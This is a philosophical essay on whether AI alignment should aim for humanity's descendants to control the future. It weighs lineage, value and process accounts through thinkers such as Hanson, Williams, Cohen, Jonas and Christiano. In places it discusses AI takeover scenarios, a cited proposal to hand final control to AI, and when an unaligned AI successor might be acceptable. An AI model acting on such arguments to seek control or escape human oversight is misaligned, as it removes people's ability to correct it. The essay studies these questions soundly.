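# Should alignment aim for our descendants to control the future, and what is the "seed of goodness" in human civilisation?

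## What does it mean for our descendants to control the future?

AI alignment is research on how to build AI systems whose goals fit with what people want, or with what is good. Much of this work deals with systems already in use, but people disagree about the field's long-run aim. Some think alignment will succeed if humanity's descendants control the long-run future. Others think the future should be good, whoever controls it. Still others care most about preserving the practices by which people discover and correct their moral mistakes.

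This disagreement matters because humans may not stay in charge. Every state so far has had human rulers, so asking who would run the future meant asking which humans would. But AI systems that plan, negotiate and do research better than people could come to make most of the important decisions, either because people give them the authority or because firms and governments that rely on human judgement fall behind those that don't. Our *successors*, meaning whatever agents hold most of the power to shape the future after us, might then not be human.

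AI developers often describe their aim as keeping humans in control. In 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called for governments and AI companies to cooperate so that humans "remain in control of the future", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Scientist Warns AI Could Outpace Human Control, Calls for Slowdowns*. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also lists "human control" as a core principle. Neither phrase specifies what humans should do with that control or why it would matter that they hold it.

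### Narrow and broad alignment

Part of the confusion comes from the word "alignment", which has two senses. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) uses the narrow one, in which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator really prefers oranges, still counts as aligned because its motive was right. The definition leaves out knowledge and skill. It also leaves out ethics, since Christiano treats getting an AI to try to do the right thing as a separate problem from working out which thing is right.

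The broad sense is older. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, defined the subject as how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". In a later version of the entry, Yudkowsky and other editors added that "good" is a placeholder for complicated ideas still under debate. So anyone who uses the broad sense needs to explain what a good outcome is.

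The goal of having our descendants control the future belongs to the broad sense of alignment. An AI that obeys a tyrant is perfectly aligned in the narrow sense, and the result could be terrible. Obedience also doesn't guarantee that humans stay in charge. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its operator told it to. Human labour would lose its economic value, citizens would lose their political influence, and machines talking to other machines would increasingly shape the culture. Conversely, an AI that refused a cruel operator's orders would fail Christiano's test but might still make the future better.

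Some usages fall in between. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets a standard that does not require anyone to be able to avoid loss of control forever, so people could solve alignment and their grandchildren could still lose control. Anthropic, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, and aims for good values and practical wisdom rather than a fixed set of "correct" values. This goes beyond obedience, but it is a plan for a particular AI model rather than for the long-term future.

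### Three accounts and three test futures

On the *lineage account*, a good future is one controlled by our descendants, and it is good because they descend from us. Someone who wants descendants in charge because they will probably be kind does not hold this account, since that person values kindness and is only predicting who will have it. People can also disagree about who counts as a descendant. Some writers include AI systems, as the economist Robin Hanson does in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023).

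On the *value account*, a good future is one that contains or pursues what is good, whoever brings it about. In *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) allows in a footnote that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes much further and recommends an eventual *handover*, a deliberate transfer of final control from humans to AI.

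On the *process account*, a good future is one in which the practices that find, test and correct values keep working. MacAskill calls something close to this "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. Such a state would plausibly have very little risk of catastrophe, many flourishing moral outlooks, many possible futures still open, and thoughtful procedures for big decisions. The idea appeals to people who doubt that anyone today knows what the best future looks like, because one can describe such a state without knowing where it leads.

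The process account has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, good procedures matter only because they are the most likely way to get good results, which makes the process account a strategy for people who hold the value account. In the stronger version, a future reached without argument and consent is worse for that reason alone, even if it is otherwise identical. MacAskill explicitly chooses not to discuss the stronger version.

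Three imaginary futures pull the accounts apart.

- **Future A.** Biological descendants of present-day humans rule. Their values are cruel, or else empty: they fill the world with things that do nobody any good.
- **Future B.** AI systems with no bodily kinship to us rule, and their values are good.
- **Future C.** A mixed civilisation of humans, AI systems and perhaps others holds values that nobody today could foresee. Its members still argue about those values and still change them when the arguments go badly.

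We need to stipulate that nobody died to bring about future B. Otherwise we would be judging both the AI systems' rule and mass killing, which is monstrous on almost any view. Discussions of AI takeover tend to conflate the two. *The standard case for delaying AI* separates them by comparing takeover with other existential risks, which are risks of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Most such disasters would end civilisation, but after an AI takeover it would continue under AI control. Future B is meant to test whether that continuation is worth anything, and it gives the value account its easiest case by supposing that the AI systems' values are good.

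| | Lineage account | Value account | Process account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** human descendants, cruel or empty values | Success | Failure | Failure if the rulers have ended open argument; otherwise undecided |
| **B:** unrelated AI systems, good values | Failure, unless AI systems count as descendants | Success | Depends on whether the AI systems keep testing their values |
| **C:** mixed civilisation, unforeseeable values, still corrects itself | Depends on how much power the human part holds | Unknown, since the values could turn out good or bad | Success |

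The lineage and value accounts lead to opposite conclusions about both A and B, so those two futures are the best test of whether someone cares about descent for its own sake. Most people will probably feel that something has gone badly wrong in A, and a defender of the lineage account has to explain that reaction without relying on the value account. Future C is harder for everyone to judge. Under the value account, it is a gamble, and anyone who still finds it attractive is presumably trusting that a civilisation which corrects itself will move towards good values more often than away from them.

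The choice between accounts matters more the further a future could fall short of the best even if humanity survives and stays in control. In MacAskill's illustration, there is an 80 per cent chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the futures that follow are on average a tenth as good as the best feasible ones. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth a tenth of the best, a gain of 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as they could be would add 90 per cent of the best value in 80 per cent of cases, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill describes the inputs as close to his own views, but they are guesses, and he is much less sure that anyone knows how to achieve the larger gain. If the inputs are even roughly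 right, aiming only to keep our descendants in control ignores most of the possible gain.

Few people hold only one of these accounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw on all three in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reject the idea that only humans should exist, hope for a future in which humans "or our descendants" live alongside strange new minds, and regard a civilisation stuck for ever with twenty-first-century values as dystopian. They also expect that if companies rush to build superintelligent AI, it will have neither good values nor any interest in other points of view, so in practice they want humans to keep the decision for now.

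### Deciding, vetoing and influencing

"Control", like "alignment", can mean several things. In the strongest sense, an agent controls an outcome if it decides which of several possibilities happens, as a monarch does when making law by decree. A weaker sense is a veto, which lets an agent block outcomes it finds intolerable but not choose among the rest. An upper house that can only reject bills has this kind of control. A still weaker sense is influence, where the agent's actions only shift the odds, as a voter's do in a large country.

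In future C, the humans might keep a veto over anything that threatened their lives or homes but decide very little else. It is unclear whether that satisfies the lineage account, because "our descendants control the future" can mean any of the three. A veto would rule out many disasters, but it would not by itself produce anything good, and its holders could use it to block moral reforms as easily as atrocities.

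People can also have control over different things, such as their own lives or the long-run future. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel uses the example of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people inside a simulated world. Those people may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. Someone who finds the film frightening may be reacting to the loss of ordinary freedom. People could lose that freedom even if long-run prospects were good, or keep it even if they were terrible.

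### Has any generation controlled the future?

Garfinkel mainly objects to the phrase "losing control of the future". Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, that states would grow, or that slavery, epidemic disease and steeper hierarchies would spread with them. Nobody really chose the modern world either. As long as societies compete hard or drift at random, Garfinkel writes, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". A few people, such as the early Christians, have had lasting influence, but that is much less than deciding how the future goes.

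If so, humanity cannot lose through AI a control that it never had. Garfinkel suggests that people who use the phrase have one of three more exact worries in mind. Even the most powerful humans might end up with unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. Or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control for the first time, by coordinating well and then locking some things in, so that they stay fixed for a very long time. (Missing that chance is bad only if the generation that got to choose would have chosen better than the default, as Garfinkel notes.)

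None of the three depends on AI systems disobeying their users. Garfinkel compares the missed chance with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed because of politics, not the bomb's design. Technical alignment research might therefore do less to secure the future than people assume, and work on coordination might do more.

Commenters told Garfinkel that AI could open up futures that people today would endorse much less than whatever future humans would otherwise have chosen. Garfinkel agreed, but answered that farming did the same by the standards of hunter-gatherers. This works as an argument about words but not as reassurance, because the precedent is grim. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* notes that mortality rose in the mid-1800s, especially among children, in what historians call the "urban penalty".

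Hanson saw no reason for people worried about drifting values to focus on AI, since human culture can already produce a very wide range of values. He did allow that AI might speed up change, and that faster change makes the drift worse for people who care about the medium term. Garfinkel, who quotes Hanson's argument, thinks biology matters more than it suggests, because biology gives humans at least a strong bias towards certain values, and AI systems need not share that bias. He accepts that the AI transition could therefore turn out much worse by our values than the farming transition did by those of hunter-gatherers. But he insists that this is a separate question from whether we will have less freedom to choose the outcome.

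Another dispute was over whether values shape history. Garfinkel thinks that technology and economics have mostly shaped it and that values followed. For example, growing support for slavery was not what led people to take up farming. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from the average society of 10,000 BC. A commenter offered vegetarianism as a counterexample. It has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel called this a good example but maintained his view for longer periods.

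The best reply to the objection is that even if humanity has never controlled its future, it may have had the *potential* to, and an AI takeover could destroy that potential. A stronger version is that AI will take control regardless, so shaping the transition is the first and last chance anyone will get to control the future. This version is less likely, because more has to be true, but the commenter who proposed it thought the stakes might justify acting as if it were true.

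This reply also reveals a difference between early farming and future B. Nobody controlled the future when farming began, but in future B someone other than humans does. If nobody controls the future, a later generation can still organise itself and take control, whereas AI systems that held power securely could prevent this. Garfinkel is therefore right that "loss of control" is a poor name if it suggests that humans once had control. The lineage account can survive this correction if it makes the more modest claim that our descendants should keep the chance to decide, and that no other agent should permanently take it from them.

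### The "seed of goodness"

"Seed of goodness" is a working label for the smallest part of present civilisation from which a good future could still grow. If that part is much smaller than the whole, it matters a great deal what it is. The term is not established in philosophy, but Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar image. They write that people today are badly equipped to choose "healthy seeds" for the long-term future, and they would like whoever plants the seeds to step back afterwards and let them grow freely.

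A similar but much older idea comes from Mencius, the Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. He held that all human beings have four "sprouts", each of which can grow into a virtue. *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 1* (Ramsey, 2018) lists them as compassion, shame, respect, and the ability to approve and disapprove. Mencius placed the sprouts in human nature, so on his view they exist wherever there are people. The seed of a good civilisation might instead lie partly in laws, libraries or habits of argument, which people can lose while remaining people, or in values that a different kind of mind could carry. Sprouts also need cultivation, and a civilisation could similarly keep its seed but never grow into anything good.

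## Why would descent matter in itself?

Defenders of the lineage account have to explain what descent passes on and why that should matter even when the descendants turn out badly.

Most parents give their children DNA, an upbringing and existence, so people rarely need to ask which of these makes someone a descendant. A sperm donor, however, passes on genes but no upbringing, and adoptive parents pass on a language, manners and perhaps a religion but no genes. Someone who built a conscious machine might give it neither DNA nor much of a culture, but would still have brought it into existence.

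The genetic link between an ancestor and a descendant weakens quickly. A child gets half of its DNA from each parent, a grandchild gets about a quarter from each grandparent, and after ten generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years, the average share inherited from one ancestor through a single line is 1/1024. Someone born in ten thousand years would reliably share with a person alive today only what all humans share, so over long periods genetic descent amounts to membership of the same species.

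Our descendants will always have come from us, however much they change, but not much follows from that. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people's moral relation to conscious robots would be more like that of parents to children than that of strangers to one another. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) introduces the idea with two drowning children, your son and a stranger, and then supposes that one of them is a thinking, feeling robot. If Schwitzgebel is right, the makers of such robots would owe them special care. But parents can owe a great deal to a child who would make a terrible ruler, so having made something is a reason to look after it but not to hope that it takes over.

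### Mind children

That leaves culture, which the boldest argument from descent relies on. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec treated intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to go their own way, like grown children, while their makers faded out. In a 2023 Quillette article, Robin Hanson credits the phrase "mind children" to Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and uses it to argue against fearing AI.

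Hanson argues that evolution has left people with an instinctive fear of strange and powerful others who live alongside them and might compete with them, but that it also favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones. On this view, it makes evolutionary sense to fear an alien invasion but not one's own offspring, so whether it makes sense to fear AI depends on which of the two it resembles.

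Hanson argues that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". He redefines a gene as whatever part of you codes for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For billions of years most such parts were in DNA, but for at least the last ten thousand years most of the human ones have been in culture. Developers want AI systems that can share a world with people, so they give them tendencies such as awe, laughter, friendship, law and inquiry. Those systems will tend to pass these on to the systems they help build. In Hanson's sense, they therefore carry our genes, and people who fight them are fighting their own children.

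Hanson offers an analogy with space travel. Suppose someone wanted to stop anyone from leaving Earth because space is much bigger, so its settlers would one day dominate Earth and might kill everyone on it. He thinks this would be a mistake, because nobody lives in space yet, so there are no rivals there. The settlers would be our descendants spreading through physical space, just as AI systems would be our descendants spreading through the space of possible minds.

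He allows an exception for people who expect their personal descendants to do badly in space, whose hostility to it might make sense. With AI, this exception could apply to nearly everyone, since nearly everyone's personal descendants do badly in a world where AI systems push humans aside. The analogy also depends on the rivals not existing yet, but AI systems already work alongside people. A descendant can be a rival too, as the grown sons of many kings were.

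A larger gap in the argument is that Hanson reasons from what natural selection favours, which nobody has to want. Natural selection favours cheating and theft whenever they help an organism reproduce. So at most he has shown that people whose fear of AI comes purely from an instinct about rivals have misapplied the instinct. Someone who fears a future without kindness has a different worry, which would apply just as much to their grandchildren.

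### Pebbles, viruses and novels

Many of Hanson's critics objected to the word "descendant". In *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blogger who writes about cultural evolution complained that Hanson's central paragraph misses a basic distinction between kinds of descent. Biologists normally use the word for offspring, and AI systems aren't offspring in that sense.

Hanson insists in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means "descendants" literally, as a technical term. He describes Darwinian selection as working on anything that tends to cause similar later things with the same tendency, and those later things are its descendants. DNA is only one example. By this definition, if you kick a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, their motion descends from yours. A computer virus descends from its programmer, and a novel descends from its author, as do the later novelists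 it influences. Pebbles aren't very valuable descendants, because they share few features with you and friction soon stops them.

A definition this broad needs a second test to pick out the descendants worth caring about. Hanson proposes that the most deserving are those that inherit the most features from you, most need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants and are most likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AI will do well on this test because it is absorbing nearly everything in human culture that it can.

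But this argument no longer relies on descent. Doing little harm to others is a moral test, and an AI could pass or fail it whether or not it descended from us. Inheriting our features doesn't guarantee anything good either, because human culture includes torture, and an AI that inherited only that would still be a descendant. The broad definition counts future B, in which unrelated AI systems with good values rule, as a success for the lineage account. But it also counts as one a future in which an AI trained on human writing kills everyone and then does nothing of any worth. Almost any AI that people could build would be a descendant under this definition, so aiming for descendants to control the future gives researchers no guidance.

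Several readers made a related complaint under Hanson's post. One pointed out that he had not argued why anyone should care about AI descendants. Instinct and tradition make people care about their biological descendants, but calling AIs "descendants" doesn't make people care about them too. Another doubted that people give moral weight to descendants as such. In this reader's view, people love particular people, and they care about humanity because of traits that humans share, such as the capacity for human-like experience.

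Descent tends to drop out of the dispute when people restate it carefully. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson as arguing that people fear AI systems more than future humans because they expect AI systems to be more likely to murder, overthrow governments and ignore property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson holds that both expectations are false, so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. Carlsmith thinks the argument depends on whether the expectations are false. That is a question about how AI systems would behave and what they would want, and ancestry could at best be evidence about it. A reply to an earlier version of the argument, in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion*, reached a similar conclusion: if Hanson simply doubts that AI values will differ much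 from ours, the disagreement is about facts, not philosophy.

The other option is to count only biological descendants. This fits ordinary speech and gives the lineage account some content, because future B now fails. But its defenders then have to explain why biology matters. Hanson complained in 2012 that people seem wary even of emulations, which are cell-by-cell computer copies of particular human brains. An emulation would have no DNA, but it would remember a human childhood and might go on loving the same people. Genetic engineers might produce people with mostly human DNA and minds that we would find completely alien. Anyone who would trust the emulation more than these people cares about something other than genes.

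Defenders of the narrow view could answer that being human matters in its own right. Several philosophers have argued for something like this, but it isn't always clear whether their arguments are meant to show that humans should continue to exist, live well, or be in charge. The lineage account depends on the last of these.

### Which side are you on?

In *The Human Prejudice*, the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams defends favouring humans without claiming that they are better than anything else. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could matter a lot or very little. They matter to us, unsurprisingly, because we are human. If we hear that there are people inside a burning building, we send help without first asking whether they are clever or kind.

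At present, no other creature can argue with us about this. Williams thinks the only moral question about other animals is how we should treat them, so he imagines aliens who can argue with us. They are fairly good-looking, very benevolent and reasonable, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have also learned that they need to run such societies themselves, and that too much pride in one's species or too much cultural independence makes a society unstable. They propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

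Williams expects that humans would split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would rally under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", and he thinks this would be a genuine ethical appeal. He compares it to Basque separatism. Loyalty to one's own people is an ethical concept, even though "Basque" isn't, and loyalty to one's species is one too. We appeal to loyalty to our species all the time without noticing, because until now there has been no other species that could make the same appeal against us.

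The collaborators accept alien rule because of moral principles that any rational being could share. But suppose the aliens study our history and conclude that our prejudices are incurable, and that this part of the universe will not improve until we are gone. Collaborators who balked at this could not rule out that their reluctance was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

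This argument comes closer to supporting human rule than anything else in the philosophical literature on humanity's value, since being in charge is most of what the aliens do wrong. It also explains why someone might resist the AI systems of future B even while conceding that they have excellent values. But the Basque comparison shows the argument's limits. Basque separatists want Basques to govern the Basque Country, not Spain, let alone everywhere that anyone might live in a million years. Similarly, loyalty to our species supports humans running their own affairs, with a veto over anyone who wants to remake them. Humans could have both in the mixed civilisation of future C without deciding how the long run goes.

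Williams sees that another species could appeal to its own membership just as we do to ours. AI systems could therefore be loyal to other AI systems, and an onlooker who belonged to neither group would have no reason to prefer human rule. Williams can accept this because he doesn't think the onlooker's opinion has any special authority. But it should trouble defenders of the lineage account, who claim that a future run by our descendants is *good*, whereas Williams gives only a reason for humans to want it. Even that reason is weak in future A, where human descendants rule cruelly, since people can be loyal to a group and still oppose its rulers.

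### The charge of speciesism

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, thinks favouring humans because they are human is a prejudice like racism, and calls it speciesism. He holds that what we may do to a creature depends on its actual characteristics, such as self-awareness and rationality, and above all on its capacity to suffer. If he is right, an AI system with those characteristics would have the same claims as a human with them, and human rule would have no special standing.

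Williams replies that the comparison with racism fails. Racists rarely thought "he's black" was a reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character, which helped to sustain the racist system. People who give "it's a human being" as a reason don't look for a further one. Humans do differ from other animals, for example in having language and technology, but these differences don't seem to be why we treat humans differently. Williams admits that this may not clear us of prejudice, since a critic could say it only shows how deep the prejudice goes.

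Williams also asks why self-awareness should be relevant when species is not. If the answer is that we happen to value self-awareness, then we happen to value human beings as well. If the answer is that it is simply better for the world to contain self-aware creatures, then we are relying on the cosmic point of view again. Singer answers that suffering is what ultimately matters. Williams responds by imagining someone who really took in all the suffering in the world at once, as the utilitarians' ideal observer does. He thinks this person would find the experience an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would want to annihilate the planet.

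This last argument overreaches. The observer wants to annihilate the planet because Williams imagines one who takes in only suffering. An observer who also took in all the joy might well want the planet to survive. Singer also doesn't need a cosmic point of view. He can start from what people already care about and point out that, by their own standards, species has little to do with how much something hurts. People have often given up other prejudices for that kind of reason.

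Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects that Williams depends on internalism, the disputed theory that you have a reason to do something only if it connects with something you already care about. If internalism is true, people who care about humanity have a reason to favour it, and nobody can argue them out of it by appealing to principles they don't care about. If it is false, they might have good reason to side with the aliens however they feel. Savulescu also thinks that Williams plays down the likeness to racism and sexism, and ignores that species membership is arbitrary.

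One reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that family ties are arbitrary too. Nobody chooses their mother, yet few people think that loving her is a prejudice. But family loyalty has limits. A mother may save her own son from drowning before she saves a stranger, but if she is a judge, she may not rig his trial. By that standard, the speciesism objection is weak against the idea that humans may look after one another first, but much stronger against the idea that humans should hold power over everyone else because they are human.

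AI also weakens one of Williams's defences. He says that a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, whereas with animals that is the only question there could be. But how we should treat them would not be the only question about AI systems that could argue back. Williams draws the same conclusion about his aliens, saying that anyone who still thought only of how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

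### Keeping humanity rather than replacing it

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. We sometimes value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. We also value some things because of their special relation to us. Most people would refuse to swap an old friend for a wittier and more generous one, and wouldn't think they had made a mistake. If humanity is valuable in that way, someone can agree that future B contains more good and still not want the swap.

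Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three ways to justify this reaction, which he calls existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism. He raises problems for the first two and argues that the third can solve them. On object-affecting conservatism, the reason to refuse is what would happen to the thing being replaced. This matters for descent because people who don't exist yet can't be replaced.

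The bias also has limits, but Cohen doesn't say exactly where they are. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay, describes the bias as non-absolute. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007) quotes a draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour the conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths, though Harry partly disagrees with that reticence. So Cohen gives us a reason to refuse a better replacement, but no way to tell how much better it would have to be before we should accept it.

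Everyone alive now will be dead in little more than a century, whoever is in charge, so anything worth conserving for the long run has to outlast individual people. Mogensen similarly observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of good lives still to come. Others, following Cohen and Johann Frick, think humanity itself is worth conserving.

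*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) contrasts two explanations of why human extinction would be terrible. On the first, we should maximise the number of happy lives. This conflicts with a common intuition, which philosophers call the intuition of neutrality, that creating an extra happy person does not in itself make the world better. On the second, humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder or a great work of art might be, and the right response is to sustain it. This explains why extinction would be terrible without requiring anyone to fill the galaxy with people. Only the second explanation gives descent any role, because if AI systems can be happy, they would serve the aim of maximising happy lives as well as humans would.

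It is then unclear what would count as humanity surviving. Frick raises this question at the end of his article but doesn't settle it. *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on the term, suggests that most people, when pressed, mean something more like a corporate body that is independent of its members than simply all the humans now alive. An orchestra can replace all its players over the years and still be the same orchestra. If humanity is like that, AI systems might gradually join it and might one day be all of it, in which case its final value could survive in future B. A defender of the narrow view will say that the members have to be biologically human, which may be true, but that is the claim they need to justify.

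Neither philosopher gives much support to human rule. People who value a painting preserve it and keep it in good condition, and a well-run reserve can sustain a species without giving it any power. Conserving humanity therefore means ensuring that humans exist and probably that they flourish, since a miserable remnant would have lost much of what made humanity worth keeping. Conservation would require human rule only if governing themselves is part of what makes humans valuable. It may well be, but even then we would have reason to conserve only their self-government.

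### Doomsday and infertility

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks how people would be affected by knowing that humanity was going to end. He asks you to suppose that you will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Few people would be indifferent on the grounds that they would already be dead, and few would decide how to feel by weighing the end of love and joy against the end of torture and genocide. Scheffler concludes that people care about more than their own experiences, and about more than whether the best consequences come about.

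He also thinks that much of ordinary life would lose its point. His main example is cancer research, which would be less worthwhile because a cure may be a long way off and its benefits would not last long. Building, political reform and having children would also be less worthwhile. Yet people willingly do such things knowing that they will die before seeing the results. Scheffler therefore argues that, in some respects, the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

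The asteroid would also kill everyone we love, so grief for them might explain the whole reaction. To rule this out, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which there have been no births for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still have a full life, and there is no particular person to mourn. James imagined apathy spreading even to music, food and sex. Scheffler finds this plausible, but his "afterlife conjecture" is only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He doubts that this would just be shock at losing a future they had grown up expecting, because he thinks people who had always known they were the last generation would have lacked that confidence from the start.

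All of this is guesswork about how people would feel in a situation nobody has been in, as Scheffler admits. Mark Johnston, who admired the lectures, still wrote of our "supposed reaction" to the doomsday scenario in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*. Some people would surely find enough worth doing in the time left, as dying people often do. Everyone who thinks about it already knows that humanity will end one day, yet hardly anyone loses heart. The conjecture must therefore be about humanity ending soon, and it leaves open how long we need our successors to last.

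It also gives very little support to biological descent, as Scheffler acknowledges. People want a personal connection to the future, so that it seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Children can provide this connection, but so can friends, nations and traditions. Members of a tradition can think of their successors as sharing their values, and of themselves as looking after those values in the meantime. This is cultural descent, and it is comforting because the values survive.

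Neither scenario leaves any successors, so neither can show whether the successors have to be human. That would take a third scenario in which the last human generation knows that AI systems will carry on after it. Scheffler's examples of projects suggest how that generation might feel. Cancer research would still lose most of its point, because nobody would be left to get cancer. Mathematics might keep nearly all of its appeal. A composer would still have an audience, if AI systems can enjoy music. A religious tradition would need successors who took it up as their own, and an archive would be a poor substitute. Presumably some of the despair would lift, and how much would depend on what the AI systems cared about. None of this depends on who is in charge, just as someone who has to leave a party early hopes that it goes on and that the guests enjoy themselves, but doesn't usually mind who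 is hosting.

### Beings who can be responsible

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that there must always be beings who are capable of having duties. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) observes that earlier ethicists took human existence for granted because nobody could end it. Kant told people to act only on principles that they could will as universal laws. That test can't rule out extinction, because the idea that humanity might one day end isn't self-contradictory. Jonas therefore proposes a new imperative, to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". It protects what he calls "the existence of mere candidates for a moral order", without whom there would be no other duties.

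*Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs the reasoning in Jonas's later books. Human beings are the only known creatures who can bear responsibility, and having that capacity obliges us to make sure that others will have it after us. We owe this to "the Idea of Man" and not to future individuals, who don't exist yet and so have no rights. Jonas supports the underlying theory with the example of a newborn baby, whose mere breathing seems to demand that we look after it. As the paper points out, someone who felt no such demand would have little reason to accept the theory. The argument also doesn't show why having the capacity for responsibility obliges us to make sure that others will have it. A promise obliges me to keep it, but not to make sure that the world always contains people who make promises.

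On who should inherit the future, though, Jonas names the capacity that makes humans special, which Williams refuses to do. Other beings might turn out to have that capacity. If an AI system could recognise another creature's need and act on it against its own interests, the argument would seem to cover that system too. Jonas might well have objected, since he traced all value to living things and their stake in staying alive. Chernilo, in *Responsibility*, describes how critical Jonas was of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms, for treating nature as inert. But in Jonas's scheme, being alive makes something an *object* of responsibility. Bearing responsibility takes a different capacity, and he gives no proof that only living things could have it.

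Jonas's verdict on future A would depend on why its human rulers are so bad. He wrote in 1972 that the generations ought to continue even with a constant excess of unhappiness over happiness, "nay, even of immorality over morality". Cruel rulers are still capable of responsibility, because only a being that could have acted well can act immorally. So for Jonas a cruel human future is better than none. But he also wanted a humanity "worthy of the human name". Chernilo quotes a later formulation in which Jonas forbids any condition of our descendants that would contradict the reason why humanity has to exist. Descendants who could no longer take responsibility for anything would be in that condition, however contented they were.

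This also gives Jonas an answer to Williams's kindly aliens. Jonas worried about drugging schoolchildren into wanting to learn and calming aggression with brain electrodes. Each time we get round a human problem this way, he thought, we take another step from "responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems". People whom wise managers had quietly relieved of their prejudices would have taken several of those steps. To stay responsible, people need to make decisions of their own that have real consequences, so Jonas's argument supports more human control than Frick's or Scheffler's. This is still only the control a citizen has, since nothing in his argument would give humans the final say over any other beings who could also bear responsibility.

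Jonas also did not want to decide what those future people should be like. In a passage that Chernilo quotes, he says the most important thing is to "keep open the horizon of possibilities", not to perpetuate one particular image of man. This is a strange aim for a defender of descent, since descendants who pursue those possibilities may end up with very little in common with their ancestors.

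## When would a successor with other origins be good enough?

If even our biological descendants may end up with little in common with us, we can't use ancestry to decide whom to trust with the future. We need another test for a *good successor*, meaning one we would have reason to be glad to see in charge even if we did not design its values. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* An AI that is unaligned in his narrow sense might be hostile to its operators, but it might also be decent and simply have its own plans.

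Christiano supposes that AI systems built by humans spread through the universe and get what they want. We might be glad because they want what we want, or we might be glad for their sake because they flourish on their own terms. He spends most of his time on the first possibility and treats the second as a plausible "plan B". In 2018 he guessed that plan B could recover about 25 per cent of the expected value that people would lose by building unaligned AI, though he thought that figure could fall to zero or rise above 90 per cent after more thought. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he still said that a bad AI outcome would be "pretty bad", though probably not literally as bad as a barren Earth.

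Under his test, an AI is a good successor if we would rather give it control than accept a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must be worth at least nine-tenths as much as an aligned AI.

### Deserving care and deserving power

Christiano distinguishes being a *moral patient*, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake (for instance because it can suffer), from having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. He thinks many people confuse the two when they feel that we should be happy for AI systems whatever they choose to do, much as parents are for their children. A deposed tyrant is a moral patient, so his guards mustn't torture him, but nobody should put him back in office. An unconscious machine that carried out a wise plan for everyone else's benefit would have preferences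 worth satisfying without being a moral patient. Whether a successor's preferences are good to satisfy matters more for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient, because whoever is in charge will decide what most of the universe contains.

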